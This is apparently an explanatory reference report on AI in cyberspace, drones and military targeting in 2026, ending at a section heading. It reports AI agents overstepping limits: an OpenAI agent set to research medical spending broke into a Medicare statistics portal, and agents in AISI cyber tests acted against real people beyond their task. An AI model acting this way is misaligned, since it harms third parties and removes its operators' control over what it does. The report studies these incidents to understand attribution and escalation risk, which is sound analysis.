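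The Australian case happened earlier but came to light later. In June an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but no personal records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

The third case involved a British government body, AISI, which reported in August that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute could resume most of its work by 1 October. If a foreign victim had traced those agents to the British state, it would have been wrong to conclude that the state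 intended the action.

### The Medicare breach day by day

In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. Except for the last row, the timeline below follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Dates are in Australian time. American accounts put the breach on 18 June because of the time difference.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
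|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | 87 | After a weekend, staff begin testing whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm it, rate its impact as low, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
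| 16 September | 89 | The directorate, an intelligence agency, contacts OpenAI |
| 17 September | 90 | The agency briefs advisers to the responsible minister, who requests an urgent meeting |
| 18 September | 91 | The minister meets the agency |
| 19 September | 92 | The offices of the prime minister and his deputy, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
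| 24 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York, has made it public |

OpenAI took 54 of the 92 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Its report went to a public inbox and took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. It attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable.

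Australia learned of the breach and its cause from the same email, so the timeline is a better guide to how quickly a victim is notified than to how quickly it can identify the attacker. In a crisis between rival states, the victim would more likely notice the intrusion first and then have to work out who was behind it. The Hugging Face attack is a closer parallel. OpenAI took a week after that attack ended to recognise its own agents, even though it had every record of what they had done, which a foreign government would not have.

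The messages also show that Australian officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. Two friendly parties can manage a few days of secrecy, but a rival that later discovered such an arrangement would probably take it for a cover-up.

### Accident or attack

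Unauthorised intrusions were hard to tell from state attacks even before AI agents existed. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders entered dozens of Pentagon computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the break-ins to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), sees the Medicare breach as the first sign that AI systems could commit hostile acts with no political decision behind them.

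A victim's own records show what an intruder did but seldom why. Services Australia searched its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. Even a perfect match would not establish the agent's purpose, because OpenAI described an agent that read program settings, listed files, left a small test file and departed, and a spy might do the same on a first visit. The best evidence of an accident is the instruction the agent received and the record of the test, both of which are on the company's computers. METR's findings about Hugging Face came more than six weeks after the attack, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an American investigator who relied on records from an American company.

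The victim also has good reason to suspect a state. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and linked about 75% of them to states, according to Fakti.bg's *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г*.

Suppose, for illustration, that states are behind 75% of such intrusions and company accidents behind 1%. Suppose also that companies admit 90% of their accidents, and that in 5% of state attacks the government gets a company to falsely claim an accident. When a company says its agent was to blame, the chance that a state was responsible is then 0.0375 ÷ (0.0375 + 0.009), or about 81%. If accidents made up 10% of intrusions, that chance would be about 29%.

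Honest explanations therefore become more believable as accidents become more common. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects accidents to become normal. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little room to correct errors. But when accidents are common, governments can also more believably pass off attacks as accidents. If they began to do this in 20% of their attacks, the chance of a state attack in the second example would rise from 29% to about 63%.

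An unprompted warning is much better evidence that an intrusion was accidental than an explanation given after the victim complains, because a spy service has no reason to report an intrusion that the victim has not noticed. OpenAI's email to Australia, for all its faults, was unprompted. Requiring companies to report such intrusions within hours, through a channel that governments monitor day and night, would make unprompted warnings more likely. The one that Presidents Trump and Xi asked their officials to set up in May 2026 could carry such reports between Washington and Beijing. The channel would help little if a company had not noticed what its agents were doing, as OpenAI had not for the first weeks after the Medicare breach.

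### Attackers, defenders and slow repairs

The argument that AI favours attackers depends on how quickly organisations can repair flaws. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw and an organisation needs 60 days to repair it, which leaves it exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the organisation halves its own to 30, it is still exposed for 29 days. Haigh therefore advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect old equipment that cannot be updated. A factory may be able to do that, but an air force cannot easily keep its maintenance-scheduling software disconnected for an entire war.

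Much of the present danger comes from long-neglected security problems. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or misused accounts. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and to let them operate on a larger scale, but not to change their basic goals.

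Defenders have advantages that may matter more over time. They can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and they may get the strongest models first if companies restrict access. AISI tried several leading models on its own systems, and each one found weaknesses worth fixing. Each fix removes a flaw permanently, so if AI also writes cleaner code, as RAND's analysts expect, attackers should eventually have fewer flaws to find.

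This argument fails if attackers can break the encryption itself. The US National Security Agency warned in December that discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, are a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information, according to CBS News. Replacing encryption across a government takes years.

These measurements don't establish whether AI favours attackers or defenders, because AISI's cyber ranges score attackers and none has yet tested a model against an AI defender that fights back. Attackers will probably have the advantage for the next few years against any organisation that is slow to fix its systems, including many governments. The forecast that defenders will have the advantage in the longer term is reasonable, but it depends on people replacing old software faster than they have so far.

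### The five questions in cyberspace

AI helps defenders find intruders and fix the flaws they use, which increases the pressure on a state to use its secret access to an enemy's network before losing it. AI could also reduce that pressure, because a state that can break in again for a few hundred dollars has less to lose by waiting. That applies mainly to ordinary networks, since access to a well-guarded military system would still be rare, and a state that had it would be more tempted to use it before losing it.

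None of the tests or incidents involved nuclear forces, so they provide no evidence that AI can disable a second-strike force. A government that reads about Zero Energy may still trust its own command networks less.

Attributing attacks is the worst problem in cyberspace. A spy, a criminal and a company's test team can all use the same commercial model, and an AI agent can act without orders from any of them. A state that wants to avoid going to war by mistake has to tolerate days or weeks of doubt about who attacked it and why.

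A government whose systems have been breached can usually wait before responding. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a network in hours, but an intrusion into a statistics portal does no damage that requires a government to retaliate the same day. Leaders have less time when the intruder reaches a system the state needs to defend itself, and may have to choose a response long before investigators have an answer.

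An advantage in cyberspace can appear with almost no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but its successor succeeded in every attempt it finished. If AISI did not foresee this despite early access to the models, a rival's intelligence service has little chance of foreseeing it. The lead may also be short, because AISI expects freely available models to have similar skills within about a year. A state that believes this has less reason to start a preventive war over the lead.

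## What has been observed with drones and autonomous weapons

None of AISI's cyber ranges had a defender who fought back. Drones in Ukraine have to work against armies that jam them, shoot at them and change tactics within weeks, so they give a better picture of AI in war. The drones' record is harder to check, because most of the figures come from the two governments at war or from companies that sell drones, all of which have reasons to exaggerate.

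### From launch to impact

A drone attack has six steps. People still do most of the work in the first five, and software increasingly does the last.

| Step | Usual practice in 2026 | Most automated systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch** | A crew launches the drone | A larger drone carries it closer and releases it |
| **Navigation** | A pilot steers, or the drone follows satellite signals | Software matches the ground below to stored images |
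| **Search** | The pilot watches the camera picture | Software scans the picture |
| **Recognition** | The pilot, sometimes with help from software | Software trained on pictures of targets |
| **Choice of target** | The pilot | Software, in a few Russian and Ukrainian systems |
| **Final approach** | The pilot or software | Software |

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer. A pilot flew a small drone towards a moving car and selected it on his screen. When the screen flashed red, he let go of the controls and the drone flew itself to the car. The company says its software can take over for the last 500 metres. A person chose the car, so this drone is not an autonomous weapon, even though nobody steered it at the end. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls such functions "task-level autonomy"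 in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

Longer flights also need automated navigation, since both armies jam satellite signals or broadcast false ones. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that its drones can navigate by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images loaded before take-off. Such software has less to compare over open water and fresh snow. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* still wants an operator to guide the drone to the target area, because an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

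Carrier drones extend the short range of small drones. Russia has used them since at least August 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Some Ukrainian units use software that lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first. These units have flown more than a hundred such missions, Euromaidan Press reports.

### What jamming does to hit rates

A pilot's radio link is most likely to fail just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to the jammers protecting the target. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official said the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Breaking Defense (2025) described machine-guided drones as three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones. These figures are unlikely to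 describe the same conditions, because three times 40% is more than 100%.

The estimates vary so much because software's advantage over a pilot depends on the enemy's jamming as well as on the software. As an invented example, suppose a pilot hits 80% of targets while the link lasts, but jamming breaks it in three attacks out of four. The pilot then hits 20% of targets overall. Software that hits 70%, with or without a link, does three and a half times as well, but without any jamming it would do slightly worse than the pilot.

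Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it suits short flights better than long ones.

Tests run by interested parties are weak evidence of how drones perform in combat. Ukraine's defence ministry had drones from seven manufacturers attack a moving armoured vehicle, with the pilot's hands off the controls for at least the last 500 metres. Six manufacturers passed, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. A team needed two hits in three attempts to pass, so a drone that hit only half the time would have an even chance of passing.

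### How many drones use AI

Ukraine's government says the country produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024. Of those the government bought, roughly 10,000, or 0.5%, could make the final approach by themselves. Breaking Defense reported that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated the armed forces wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones they bought in 2025. The outlet expected this to increase killing power twelvefold. But if the number of drones stayed the same and the guided half hit three to four times as often, hits would rise to only 2 to 2.5 times the old number, so most of a twelvefold gain would have to come from a much larger fleet.

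No reliable count shows how close Ukraine came to its aim. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that AI-guided drones seem to be a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed so far. That total includes the early years of the war, so the current share could be much higher.

Use of these drones seems to be growing fast. The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, though it gives no starting number. Trench Art reports that AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Hornet, one of these fixed-wing drones, can fly more than 200 kilometres and can detect and track targets with AI. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions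 in Russia strikes*) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day. The source counted drones used, so the number of targets hit is unknown.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says that drones account for over 95% of strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure covers all drones, most of which may use no AI. It may also exaggerate their share, because drones, unlike artillery shells, film their own attacks.

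### Claims of fully autonomous killing

Reports of machines choosing whom to kill predate the large-scale use of AI guidance in Ukraine. In 2021, a United Nations panel wrote that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020 and had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone.

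Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Fedorov has also said that Ukrainian quadcopters killed soldiers in autonomous mode that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. But McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, notes that reports of autonomous quadcopters in the same area describe them as pre-programmed, so it is unclear whether they selected their own targets.

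Russia's V2U drone provides stronger evidence. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but no equipment for an operator to control them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds that V2Us have appeared to select targets independently in battle. The lack of control equipment shows that nobody could have steered the drones after launch, but not how much their operators had decided beforehand.

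The best-documented deaths occurred at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. They said the drone had no antenna and that none of the half-dozen drones in its group transmitted radio signals. The drone carried a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer. The computer's memory was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object to attack. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to find a target there, such as a propane tank.

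Reporters photographed minicomputers in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the reporters published no pictures of the drone that killed the three people. The account of that drone's code comes from the Ukrainian side. If that account is right, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon, though its software could choose only among the objects at one petrol station. McAuliffe calls this partial autonomy. The deaths were also partly a flying accident. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

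In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the analyst Rob Lee says that Russia now uses AI in Molniya drone attacks on Zaporizhzhia and long-range Geran drone attacks on Kyiv, but that the software still makes many recognition errors. Zaporizhzhia's defenders try to cause more of these errors by propping plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Bondar, the former adviser, also thinks full autonomy has not yet lived up to its promise.

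Limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one without changing how it looks. The campaign group Human Rights Watch counts 76 countries that want to negotiate binding rules. It says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened a UN report on the subject in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*.

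### Drones at sea

Ukraine has almost no large warships, but in February 2024 its uncrewed boats sank two Russian warships, the corvette *Ivanovets* and the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov*. Attacks with sea drones and missiles led Russia to move much of its Black Sea Fleet away from Sevastopol. Ukraine says its boats have since used missiles to shoot down a helicopter and fighter jets.

Operators mostly steered these boats over satellite links, so the campaign is stronger evidence for the value of cheap remote-controlled weapons than for that of AI. A navy might still want more autonomy, because a boat that could find a ship by itself would not depend on a foreign company's permission. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the fleet.

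The sinkings are encouraging for Taiwan, which would also have to stop large ships. But Ukraine had months to try one design after another in a nearly enclosed sea, whereas a landing on Taiwan might succeed or fail in days.

### Mass programmes and Taiwan

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 to offset China's larger numbers. The armed forces had received hundreds by the deadline, according to press reports. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, has said he wants to use drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" and hold up an invasion for about a month while other forces arrive.

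A newer programme, Drone Dominance, concentrates on small attack drones. It planned to buy 30,000 at about $5,000 each in a first round ending in mid-2026, rising to 150,000 at about $2,300 each in the last round. In 2024, Ukraine made drones at a rate of 30,000 every five days. Most drones of this size cannot cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has added a $500 million challenge for longer-range strike drones to the second round. The Hornet has enough range to cross the strait, and its maker demonstrated it at a military exercise in California in July 2026.

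China publishes no comparable targets or delivery figures. It has shown drones that launch in swarms from trucks, and an old J-6 fighter converted to fly without a pilot. An unconfirmed report from late 2024 described an order for nearly a million small attack drones by 2026. Such displays and unconfirmed reports are poor evidence of what the PLA could use now. China's lead in drone manufacturing is better established. China also makes many of the motors, batteries and cameras in other countries' drones, and could stop selling them in a war. In 2025, Taiwan planned to buy nearly 50,000 drones without Chinese parts by 2027.

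*Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary war over Taiwan in 2027 in which Chinese drone swarms help defeat the United States. The story is a warning meant to speed up American procurement. The report was written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group whose chair, Eric Schmidt, has also invested in military drones.

### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defence

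RAND's dissertation on robots and war found that machines could make war more tempting by reducing a state's losses. Ukraine is a poor test of this, because Russia invaded in 2022, before either side had AI-guided drones in large numbers. The fighting since then suggests that machines do not prevent heavy losses in a war of conquest, because an army still needs people to take and hold ground. By Western estimates, more than a million Russian soldiers have been killed or wounded.

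Lyons and colleagues call today's battlefield "largely defensive dominant". Cheap sensors make it difficult to gather forces unseen, and cheap drones can destroy the forces that do gather. AI could also help defenders in the air. In a combat trial in 2026, a Ukrainian interceptor shot down a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. Ukraine's defence minister claimed in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) that the operator clicked once on the target and software did 95% of the work.

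If, for illustration, an interceptor costs $3,000, a Shahed costs $35,000, and one interceptor in three hits, the defender spends an average of $9,000 to shoot down each Shahed. The defender would spend more than the attacker only if fewer than about one in twelve hit. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, more than a hundred Shaheds. Russia has responded to the interceptors with jet-powered Shaheds that fly at 500–600 kilometres an hour and with jammers mounted on the drones, so the defender's cost advantage may not last.

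The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of war. Drones make it cheaper to bombard a country but harder to occupy it. A Chinese government that read the evidence this way might abandon an invasion of Taiwan and consider a blockade or a long bombardment instead, though either could still draw in the United States.

Cheap drones can also give an advantage to the side that attacks by surprise. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks hidden near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Pilots controlled the drones remotely, and Ukraine said that AI could take over if the link failed. Lyons and colleagues warn that a battlefield with nowhere to hide raises the risk of pre-emption even as it favours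 defence.

### Shooting down drones and crewed aircraft

President Trump's decision not to bomb Iran over a lost drone in 2019 fits a wider pattern, though not a perfect one.

| Incident | Aircraft shot down or lost | People lost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, May 1960** | American U-2 | Pilot captured | A summit collapsed |
| **Turkey, October 2015** | Russian-made drone | None | Russia denied owning it |
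| **Turkey, November 2015** | Russian Su-24 | Pilot killed | Russia imposed sanctions and sent more air defences to Syria |
| **Israel, February 2018** | Iranian drone | None | Israel bombed the drone's control site in Syria |
| **Israel, the same day** | Israeli F-16 | Two crew injured | Israel attacked a dozen Syrian and Iranian targets |
| **Black Sea, March 2023** | American MQ-9 drone | None | The United States protested and resumed flights |
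| **Poland, September 2025** | Several Russian drones | None | NATO consulted and strengthened its air patrols |

The Turkish cases are the closest comparison. Within six weeks, Turkey shot down a drone and a crewed jet near the same border, and only the jet caused a crisis. However, Russia could deny that the drone was its own, but it could not deny the jet, whose pilot was killed. Even the loss of the jet did not lead Russia to attack Turkey. The Israeli case shows that a drone can start an escalation by crossing a border, whatever happens after it is shot down.

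States seem to respond mainly to the deaths a drone attack causes. In January 2024 a drone from an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan. The United States treated the attack as no less serious for the lack of a pilot and struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

Losing a drone may therefore be less likely to lead to escalation than losing a crewed aircraft, but governments know this and send drones where they would not send pilots. If drone incidents were a tenth as likely to escalate but ten times as common, the total risk would be unchanged. A few well-known cases cannot show which effect is larger, especially because small incidents that led to nothing seldom become well known.

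### The five questions for drones

Ukraine's attack in June 2025 bears out the argument that large, known air bases reward striking first. Scattered drones are a much poorer target.

Ukraine has used drones to damage parts of Russia's nuclear forces, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons and, in May 2024, an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and it could still retaliate with its submarines and land-based missiles. A state that relied mainly on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons would be more vulnerable to such attacks.

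Wreckage helps a victim identify a drone's maker, although cheap components reveal little because anyone can buy a used Nvidia minicomputer. Wreckage may not show what the drone's user intended. After the incursion into Poland, Russia said it had not planned to hit anything there, and Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. If a drone is autonomous, its user could also blame the software for choosing the target.

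Leaders usually have more time to decide how to respond to a drone attack than to a missile attack. A propeller-driven Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs more than three hours to cover 600 kilometres. Leaders lose that time when drones are hidden in a truck near their target. Automated interceptors act in seconds, so governments have to decide in advance what the interceptors may shoot at, particularly near crewed aircraft.

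A rival would have less warning of a lead in autonomy than of a lead in numbers, because more autonomous drones can look the same as earlier ones. Before the Zaporizhzhia attack, Ukraine had identified Russian drones with a camera, a minicomputer and no antenna, but it did so by examining wreckage, which two powers at peace would not have.

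## What has been observed in intelligence, targeting and command

The software that helps officers choose targets runs on classified computers, so it is harder to study than a drone's code, which investigators can read from the wreckage. Most public knowledge of this software comes from officials' speeches, journalists' unnamed sources and armies' denials. In 2026 such sources described two serious American mistakes. One was a strike on an Iranian school, though nobody has confirmed whether AI played a part in it. The other was a false report about a Chinese ship, which a chatbot caused, according to these accounts.

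### From raw data to a target

A decision-support system can help at every step between a camera and a weapon, and a person can stop a mistake at each one.

| Step | What the software does | How a person can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Marks possible targets in images and video | Look at the image |
| **Combination** | Links each object to intercepted messages, maps and older files | Check that the files are current and describe the same object |
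| **Nomination** | Adds the object to a list, with coordinates and a priority | Reject it or ask for more evidence |
| **Vetting** | Compares the list with records of schools, hospitals and other protected sites | Have an outside analyst examine the evidence |
| **Approval** | Suggests a weapon and a time | Refuse |

People at later steps usually see less of the evidence. An analyst looks at the video, while a commander may see only a labelled dot on a map. The commander can refuse to strike, but has little evidence for checking whether the label is right.

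The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after employees protested. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson recalls that Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, wanted "a kind of Google Earth for war", where a user would click on a white dot on a digital map, take its coordinate and target it. The idea was controversial within his team, but the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies, now works much like this.

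A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 20 soldiers using Maven could match a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bloomberg reported the same year that Maven recognised tanks correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. Recognition has probably improved since then. But if 20 people do the work of 2,000, each is responsible for a hundred times as many judgements, and there are fewer colleagues to notice a mistake.

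### The first day of the war with Iran

American forces used language models in at least two operations in early 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that they used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, Claude was running inside the Maven software, according to an NPR broadcast transcribed in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that, in the first 24 hours, the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. These accounts don't establish what Claude itself did, which matters because a model that ranks targets has much more influence than one that summarises documents for an analyst.

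On the first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' primary school in southern Iran and killed more than 165 people, most of them pupils. A preliminary military investigation found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. CNN's sources said that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had produced the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. It is unclear whether anyone started an optional vetting process that might have found the note. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to lead Project Maven, is one of the sharpest critics.

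Striking 1,000 targets in a day means one every 86 seconds. Checking each for an hour would take 42 people working around the clock. But haste on the day is a poor explanation for this mistake, because a school is a fixed target and Central Command reviewed its targets before the war. Old records have also caused such mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, because the CIA had misidentified the building and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its former address.

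Software might have prevented the school strike, since it is good at finding one note among millions of files. Investigators would need to know which files the system searched, what it displayed and who looked at it. When Military Times reported on the inquiries, officials had not answered the central question of whether a person had verified the target.

### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises the question of how much a person must do for a decision to count as human. The Israeli military has publicly described a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call described another, Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that early in the war Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found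 errors in about 10% of cases. They also said that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli military denied that Lavender chose targets. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database analysts used to cross-reference intelligence. It also said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and Israeli orders.

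The two accounts agree that a person approved each strike but disagree about what that person did before approving it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, and a quick check that they were men would leave most of them there. The military could answer the claim by letting outsiders examine records of how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected. Without such records, the testimony of six officers is serious evidence about how some units worked, but it cannot show how the whole army worked.

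The war in Gaza provides little evidence about war between great powers, because neither Hamas nor the civilians could respond to a mistake as a nuclear-armed state might. But it suggests that people can follow a rule requiring human approval while doing almost no checking.

### What companies allow

AI companies can restrict how military customers use their models by contract, by training the models to refuse some requests, or by cutting off access. Anthropic ruled out using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Defense Department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to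 stop using the company's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to replace them.

A system that lists targets for an officer to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon, so Claude could have done everything reporters attribute to it within the limits Anthropic set. The EurAsian Times confuses these two uses of AI when it concludes that Amodei's warning went unheeded. Neither of the two mistakes of 2026 was of the kind Anthropic had tried to prevent.

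The department argued that elected governments should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that a supplier able to withdraw it in wartime is itself a danger. Anthropic's best argument was that a model's maker knows better than a general how often it fails. The department has the stronger case on who should have the final say, but Anthropic is more persuasive that the decision-maker needs to know how often the model fails before deciding.

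A single company's refusal also has limited effect, because the military can turn to other suppliers. The ban on Anthropic was brief, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, but Elon Musk's SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made their own agreement in May. Google, which had left Maven in 2018, in February 2025 dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. That July it won a defence contract worth $200 million, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*.

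In September 2025, Microsoft enforced a limit on military use by cutting an Israeli intelligence unit off from some cloud and AI services, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' intercepted phone calls. Microsoft could do this because the data was on its servers. A company that installs its model on a military's classified network sees much less of how the military uses it.

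### The misidentified cargo

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military began planning to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a false report circulated that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The public learned of the report on 18 September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

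The story relies on unnamed sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

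The press accounts include no official confirmation or denial. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the original information came from, responded to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

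The sources described the following sequence. The last column lists ordinary checks that could have caught the error, which are this reference's own suggestions.

| Stage | What reportedly happened | What could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Original information** | The Hawaii headquarters supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo | Comparing the manifest with port and customs records |
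| **First use of AI** | An analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components | Opening every document behind the answer |
| **Second use of AI** | The analyst used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report | A label showing which conclusions came from a chatbot |
| **Distribution** | The report went out across the military | A second analyst reading the evidence before release |
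| **Planning** | Commanders treated it as ordinary intelligence and prepared a boarding | Asking for a second, independent source |
| **Final review** | Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely and discovered the chatbot's error | This check worked |

Accounts of the first use of AI differ on how the chatbot got its material. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave it that mixture. An analyst who had chosen the documents could have checked the chatbot's answer against them. If the chatbot searched secret databases by itself, the analyst may not have known which documents to check.

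The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A cautious reader may doubt an answer that is recognizably from a chatbot. Once the analyst had put it into the usual format, it looked like the kind of document that officers trust, as Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* points out. Its recipients could reasonably assume that a trained person had weighed the evidence.

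That assumption makes a chain of checks much weaker than it seems. Suppose four people each miss one false report in five. If each examines the evidence separately, only one false report in 625 gets past all of them. If the first examines the evidence and the other three only read that person's report, one in five gets through.

Nobody has explained publicly why officials took a closer look. The military may always re-examine the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, which would mean a safeguard worked as intended, though late, or the United States may have been lucky that one officer was suspicious. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about which checks anyone applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

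### How common such errors could be

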